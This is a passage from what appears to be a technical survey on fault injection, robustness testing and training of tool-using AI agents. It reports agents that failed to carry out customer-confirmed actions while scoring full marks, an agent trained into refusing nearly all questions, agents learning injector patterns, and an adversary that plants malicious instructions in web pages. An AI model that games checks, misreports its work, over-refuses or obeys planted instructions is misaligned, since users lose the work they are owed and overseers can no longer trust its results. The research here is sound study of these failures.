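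The full version processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when faults interrupted it while it was saving its evidence. The results come from 24 underlying cases, reused many times in a controlled system, so they don't predict how often live agents duplicate actions.

### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that passes on a false result may have ignored evidence against it or had none. SSCBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, includes a fault only if the agent has a permitted way to discover it before relying on the result. Otherwise, they argue, the test is not fair evidence about the agent's judgement. The evidence available to the agent must be at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same record and be enough to contradict it.

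An agent that could have checked a report didn't necessarily do so. In SSCBench's main analysis, the agent relied on the false report of a flight change in 101 of 141 runs. Of those 101 runs, 17 had timely evidence against the report, 27 had late evidence, and in the other 57 the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. Only the 17 runs with timely evidence can support a claim that the agent relied on the report despite evidence against it.

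Agents differed sharply in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76 of 115.

In a lineage search, the fault counts as a real cut even if the agent could not have discovered it, because the user still gets a wrong result. The test needs to be fair to the agent when the tester wants to blame the agent rather than the tools around it.

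It also matters when the tester checks. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end, so a check of its last message might pass those runs. That may be acceptable if the agent only told the customer something wrong and then corrected it. But if it had meanwhile cancelled a hotel to fit the supposed new flight, the correction would not restore the booking. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects.

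### Designing the outcome check

The tester should check the final state in the target's own records, because a tool can report success without making the change. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, requires the task's tests to pass at the end and anything that should not have changed to remain intact. After a repair, it also requires an observation from after the agent's last change.

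When a run reports an answer, the tester also needs evidence that the answer is right. The best evidence is an independently known value. Without one, the tester can trace each figure to its source, but must also check that the source is correct and complete. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* illustrates the problem of an incorrect source.

In one test, *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) gave agents the wrong datasheet without telling them. A check searched the intended datasheet for the passages the agents quoted. It correctly flagged all 11 runs that included a quotation, but it could not distinguish the six in which the agent answered from the five in which it declined. A second check has to do that, because a refusal and a wrong answer carry different risks. Where the data was incomplete, an independent row count would have shown that half of the revenue file was missing.

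The check also needs limits on side effects, such as "exactly one payment to this supplier and no other changes". The tester needs a log of every action to enforce these limits, because duplicate actions can be invisible in the final state. A run that relies on access the task did not grant should not count as recovery, even if the answer is right.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the agent followed procedure or completed what the customer agreed to. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 GPT-5 runs on airline tasks. All had received full marks, but a language model had flagged them for breaking procedure, and 30 of them had in fact done so. In seven cases, the customer confirmed a transfer or cancellation that the agent then failed to carry out.

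A check can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that was required to use a calculator tool but correctly worked out 248 + 259 = 507 itself. If the tester only wants to know whether the customer gets the right price, rejecting that run would create a false cut. If company policy requires a calculator record, the run should fail. The tester has to decide which standard applies before the search begins, because changing the check halfway through changes which recorded supports are valid.

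## Using fault combinations to repair, test and train agents

The six-run search found three confirmed cuts for the invoice agent: {C}, {B, W} and {F, S}. Each suggests a repair. {C} contains a single fault, so the agent has no fallback for the customer lookup. Engineers could add one, such as a saved copy of the customer list. {B, W} contains two faults, so the agent already has two sources for the invoice total and needs a third to keep working if both fail.

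Engineers can also harden a tool by changing the agent or its harness so that the agent can still complete the task when that tool fails. They might add a retry, a saved copy or a second provider. Hardening one tool in each cut is enough, because no cut then breaks every route. For the invoice agent, that means hardening C, either B or W, and either F or S. The four possible combinations match the agent's four supports, because protecting it against every cut amounts to making one complete route fault-proof.

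### Choosing what to harden

When an agent or service handles many tasks, some repairs help more of them than others. Tan and colleagues treat choosing which calls to harden as a Partial Max-SAT problem, in which a solution must satisfy every "hard" clause and as many "soft" clauses as possible. Each confirmed cut becomes a clause that is true if engineers harden at least one call in the cut. Clauses are hard for high-priority requests and soft for all others. A budget limits how many calls engineers can harden.

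Suppose the invoice task has high priority and engineers can harden three tools. Three less important tasks each have one cut: {W} for a sales report, {B, W} for a list of unpaid invoices, and {S} for a summary of supplier news.

| Tools hardened | Lower-priority cuts removed |
| --- | --- |
| C, B, F | {B, W} |
| C, B, S | {B, W} and {S} |
| C, W, F | {W} and {B, W} |
| C, W, S | All three |

The best choice is C, W and S, although the agent's first run used C, B and F.

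FastFI first lists the minimal ways to satisfy the hard clauses and picks the one that also satisfies the most soft clauses. It then uses the rest of the budget on the remaining soft clauses. This can miss the best answer. For example, there might be one hard clause (P ∨ Q), a budget of two, and four soft cuts: {P, R} in two different requests, {Q} and {R}. FastFI picks P because it removes two soft cuts and Q removes only one. Its second choice can remove only one more, for a total of three, whereas hardening Q and R would have removed all four.

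FastFI still did better than a greedy method that adds one call at a time. On Train Ticket with three copies of each service, hardening 17 calls removed 74% of the lower-priority cuts, compared with 55% for the greedy method. On Online Boutique, a sample shop, hardening seven calls removed 85%, compared with 75%. On the other two applications, whose requests share no calls, both methods removed the same percentage.

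Tan and colleagues checked the repairs by injecting the known cuts again. With a large enough budget, none caused a failure. This check doesn't test whether the repairs created new weaknesses. For example, if engineers keep the saved customer list in the warehouse, {C, W} becomes a cut. An outdated list could also give the agent the wrong customer number. Engineers therefore need to repeat the search after a repair, as well as replay the old cuts.

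An agent may also ignore a fallback that engineers have added. In *Bench2Robust*, describing the alternatives in the prompt helped a small model. Adding to the prompt a record of which recoveries had worked, updated after each task, raised the model's success rate under faults by another seven percentage points.

### Testing with cuts or with random faults

Confirmed cuts make a good regression suite, a set of tests that engineers repeat after every change to catch old failures coming back. Injecting random faults at a fixed rate instead measures how often the agent succeeds when faults occur at that rate. *ReliabilityBench* does this, as do Rabanser and colleagues, who limit their measures to natural variation and incidental faults. A suite of cuts is closer to an attack, because the tester chooses faults that make the agent fail.

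The following calculation for the invoice agent shows how much the results can differ. It assumes that tools fail independently and stay down for the whole run, and that each repair always works.

| Agent | Runs that fail in the suite of three cuts | Runs that fail with each tool down 20% of the time | Runs that fail with each tool down 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any repair | 100% | 26% | 1.02% |
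| After a repair that removes {C} | 67% | 8% | 0.02% |
| After a repair that removes {B, W} | 67% | 23% | 1.01% |

Both repairs improve the suite score by the same amount, but only the first makes much difference in ordinary use. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often each set of faults occurs and how often the agent fails under it. The suite doesn't measure how often faults occur, so a tester can't estimate the failure rate from its score alone. A tester who has measured the tools' failure rates can combine them with the cuts to estimate it, as in the last column, but the estimate will be too low if the search missed a cut or the tools tend to fail together.

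Random fault injection can estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, but only if the injected faults resemble real ones in kind and frequency. A score measured at one fault rate is a poor guide to the score at another. In *Bench2Robust*, an untrained agent completed 53.2% of tasks when each call had a 5% chance of a random fault, and 21.6% when the chance was 40%.

A suite is also a poor way to compare agents. If a tester builds it from one agent's failures, that agent will do badly by design, while an equally unreliable agent with different weaknesses may do well. A suite built from tool faults also misses failures elsewhere. Woo and colleagues cite AgentChaos, a benchmark that injects faults into the connection between the agent and its language model and reports drops in success of up to 50 percentage points. A tester therefore needs to test faults in both the tools and that connection.

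### Training on injected failures

Several research groups have trained models to recover from tool faults. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected seven types of failure into recorded runs. They cut each failed run at the error and had GPT-5 write a recovery, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. At run time, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 example failures and follows the recovery listed for it.

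With this training and the lookup, the model Gemma-3-12B recovered from 90% of failures, up from 24%. Without the lookup, it recovered from 61%, while CRITIC, a rival method that could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time, recovered from 76%. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, which may have favoured agents that recover the way GPT-5 does.

Other groups use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the most reward. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added random tool faults and unclear user requests to at most half of the attempts, and increased the difficulty whenever the success rate with faults came within five percentage points of the rate without them. On retail tasks with faults, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 43.2% of the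 time, compared with 37.7% after the same kind of training without faults. It also did slightly better on tasks without faults. Some of the same researchers built the benchmark with faults, which uses the same two categories of disturbance, so the test may resemble the training.

Training with too many faults can be worse than training with none. When Chen and colleagues disturbed every training attempt, a smaller model's success on delivery tasks with faults fell from 21.5% to 13.3%, below the 16.0% it reached with no faults in training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, also found that random tool failures could noticeably harm trip-planning agents. Successful example runs in that study averaged 9.2 tool calls, so even a 5% fault rate per call would cause at least one fault in more than a third of such runs.

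*Bench2Robust* controls whether the agent can complete each training task by retrying, has to switch tools, or finds every viable route blocked. After reinforcement learning, the small model's success on new retail tasks with faults rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, with no clear loss on tasks without faults. The gain was only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on general function calls, so much of what it learned seems specific to retail. Each result also comes from a single training run.

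*Bench2Robust* takes its routes from a prepared list, but some methods use the agent's own runs. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns each failed attempt into a new exercise by adding a diagnosis of the error and letting the model try again from there. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds new environments around an agent's recent failures, but improves the harness and leaves the model unchanged.

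*AdvSim2Real* (2026) comes closest to starting from successful runs. It trains web agents against an adversary that hides malicious instructions in web pages. The adversary earns a reward only if a run that succeeded without its instruction fails when replayed with it. But the adversary produces attacks rather than tool failures, and it learns by trial and error instead of identifying which steps the success depended on. None of these projects uses the lineage of an agent's successful runs to select tool faults.

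### How cuts could set the training tasks

Lineage-driven search could supply such faults. The following procedure is a proposal that combines the search with ideas from these projects, and none of them has tested it:

1. Choose tasks that the agent usually completes without faults, and search for cuts in each.
2. Make some exercises by injecting all but one of the faults in a cut. Blocking B but not W, for example, lets the agent practise a fallback it already has.
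3. Make harder exercises by injecting a whole cut, provided that an independent solver can still complete the task. With B and W blocked, the old invoice in the mail folder might be an acceptable source.
4. Make a few exercises in which every correct route is blocked, and reward an honest report of failure.
5. Mix these exercises with fault-free runs, train the agent, and search again.

The whole cuts in step 3 are useful only if the agent sometimes survives them. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. With eight attempts per task, as in the trip-planning study, an agent that survives 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 8% for an agent that survives 1% of the time. *AdvSim2Real* handles this by favouring tasks that the agent solves about half the time. For harder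 cuts, the trainer could add hints, as *Bench2Robust* does with its recovery advice.

Rewarding honest reports in step 4 is risky, because the agent may learn to give up on everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions. This may be because an untrained agent is so rarely right that it can expect more reward from refusing than from trying. *Bench2Robust* avoids this problem by giving no reward for stopping correctly, but then the reward itself doesn't train the agent to stop.

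Luo and colleagues suggest a better approach. They create pairs of tasks with the same request, one possible and one impossible, and check that no unintended route makes the impossible one solvable. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the possible task and declines the impossible one, so an agent that always gives up passes no pairs. For the invoice agent, one task could block B and the other could block every source of the total.

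With this method, the improved harness raised correct refusals from 61.7% to 83.3% on 60 new pairs, and completion of the possible tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%. It remains untested whether scoring by pairs would also prevent mass refusal when training the model itself.

### When cuts expire

Cuts describe one version of an agent and may no longer hold after training. If the agent learns to find invoices in the mail folder, {B, W} stops being a cut. Training can also remove a fallback. If the agent stops using the warehouse, {B} becomes a cut, but the old formula would still count the warehouse as a working route, so the tester has to recheck the supports as well as the cuts.

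Luo and colleagues similarly argue that fixed tasks become less informative as the harness adapts to them. They add a new batch of tasks only if the current agent fails enough of them. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* warns that error examples collected in advance stop matching the mistakes the model makes.

Frequent searches would take many runs. At 84 runs per search, as for the invoice agent, searching 1,000 similar tasks would take 84,000 runs, about twice the roughly 40,000 attempts in the trip-planning study's whole training run (1,000 tasks with eight attempts each, repeated five times). A trainer could save runs by using the training attempts as tests, since they already show whether the current agent survives each fault set. Cuts that the agent has learned to survive are no longer useful as exercises, but they are still useful in the regression suite because a later version of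 the agent may fail on them again.

### Learning the injector's habits

An agent can also learn patterns in the injected faults that don't hold in real use. In *Bench2Robust*, a tool that isn't blocked for the whole task never has more than two random faults in a row, so a third attempt never hits a random fault. An agent could learn to try exactly three times. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because when the tests allowed three faults in a row, the trained agent with its recovery advice still beat the untrained one by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 22.2 under the original limit.

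Training on cuts could teach the agent unintended shortcuts. If the warehouse works every time B alone fails, the agent may learn to trust the warehouse without checking. Varying the error messages, the timing of faults and the tools that still work would make such shortcuts less useful. The injector should also deliver errors the way the real harness does, since Woo and colleagues showed that changing where the same message appears can change whether a model retries. Their October 2026 survey of software for running or routing models found none that rewrites failed tool results, so an injector should normally put the error in the tool's result.

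The final test should include kinds of faults that were absent from the agent's training. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) used errors such as missing arguments for training, and acknowledges that deployed agents may face others, including partial outages and changing tools. Vuddanti and colleagues report that *PALADIN* also handles unfamiliar errors, but their rates for three of the four models match those in the main experiment after rounding, so it is unclear whether the rates come from a separate test.
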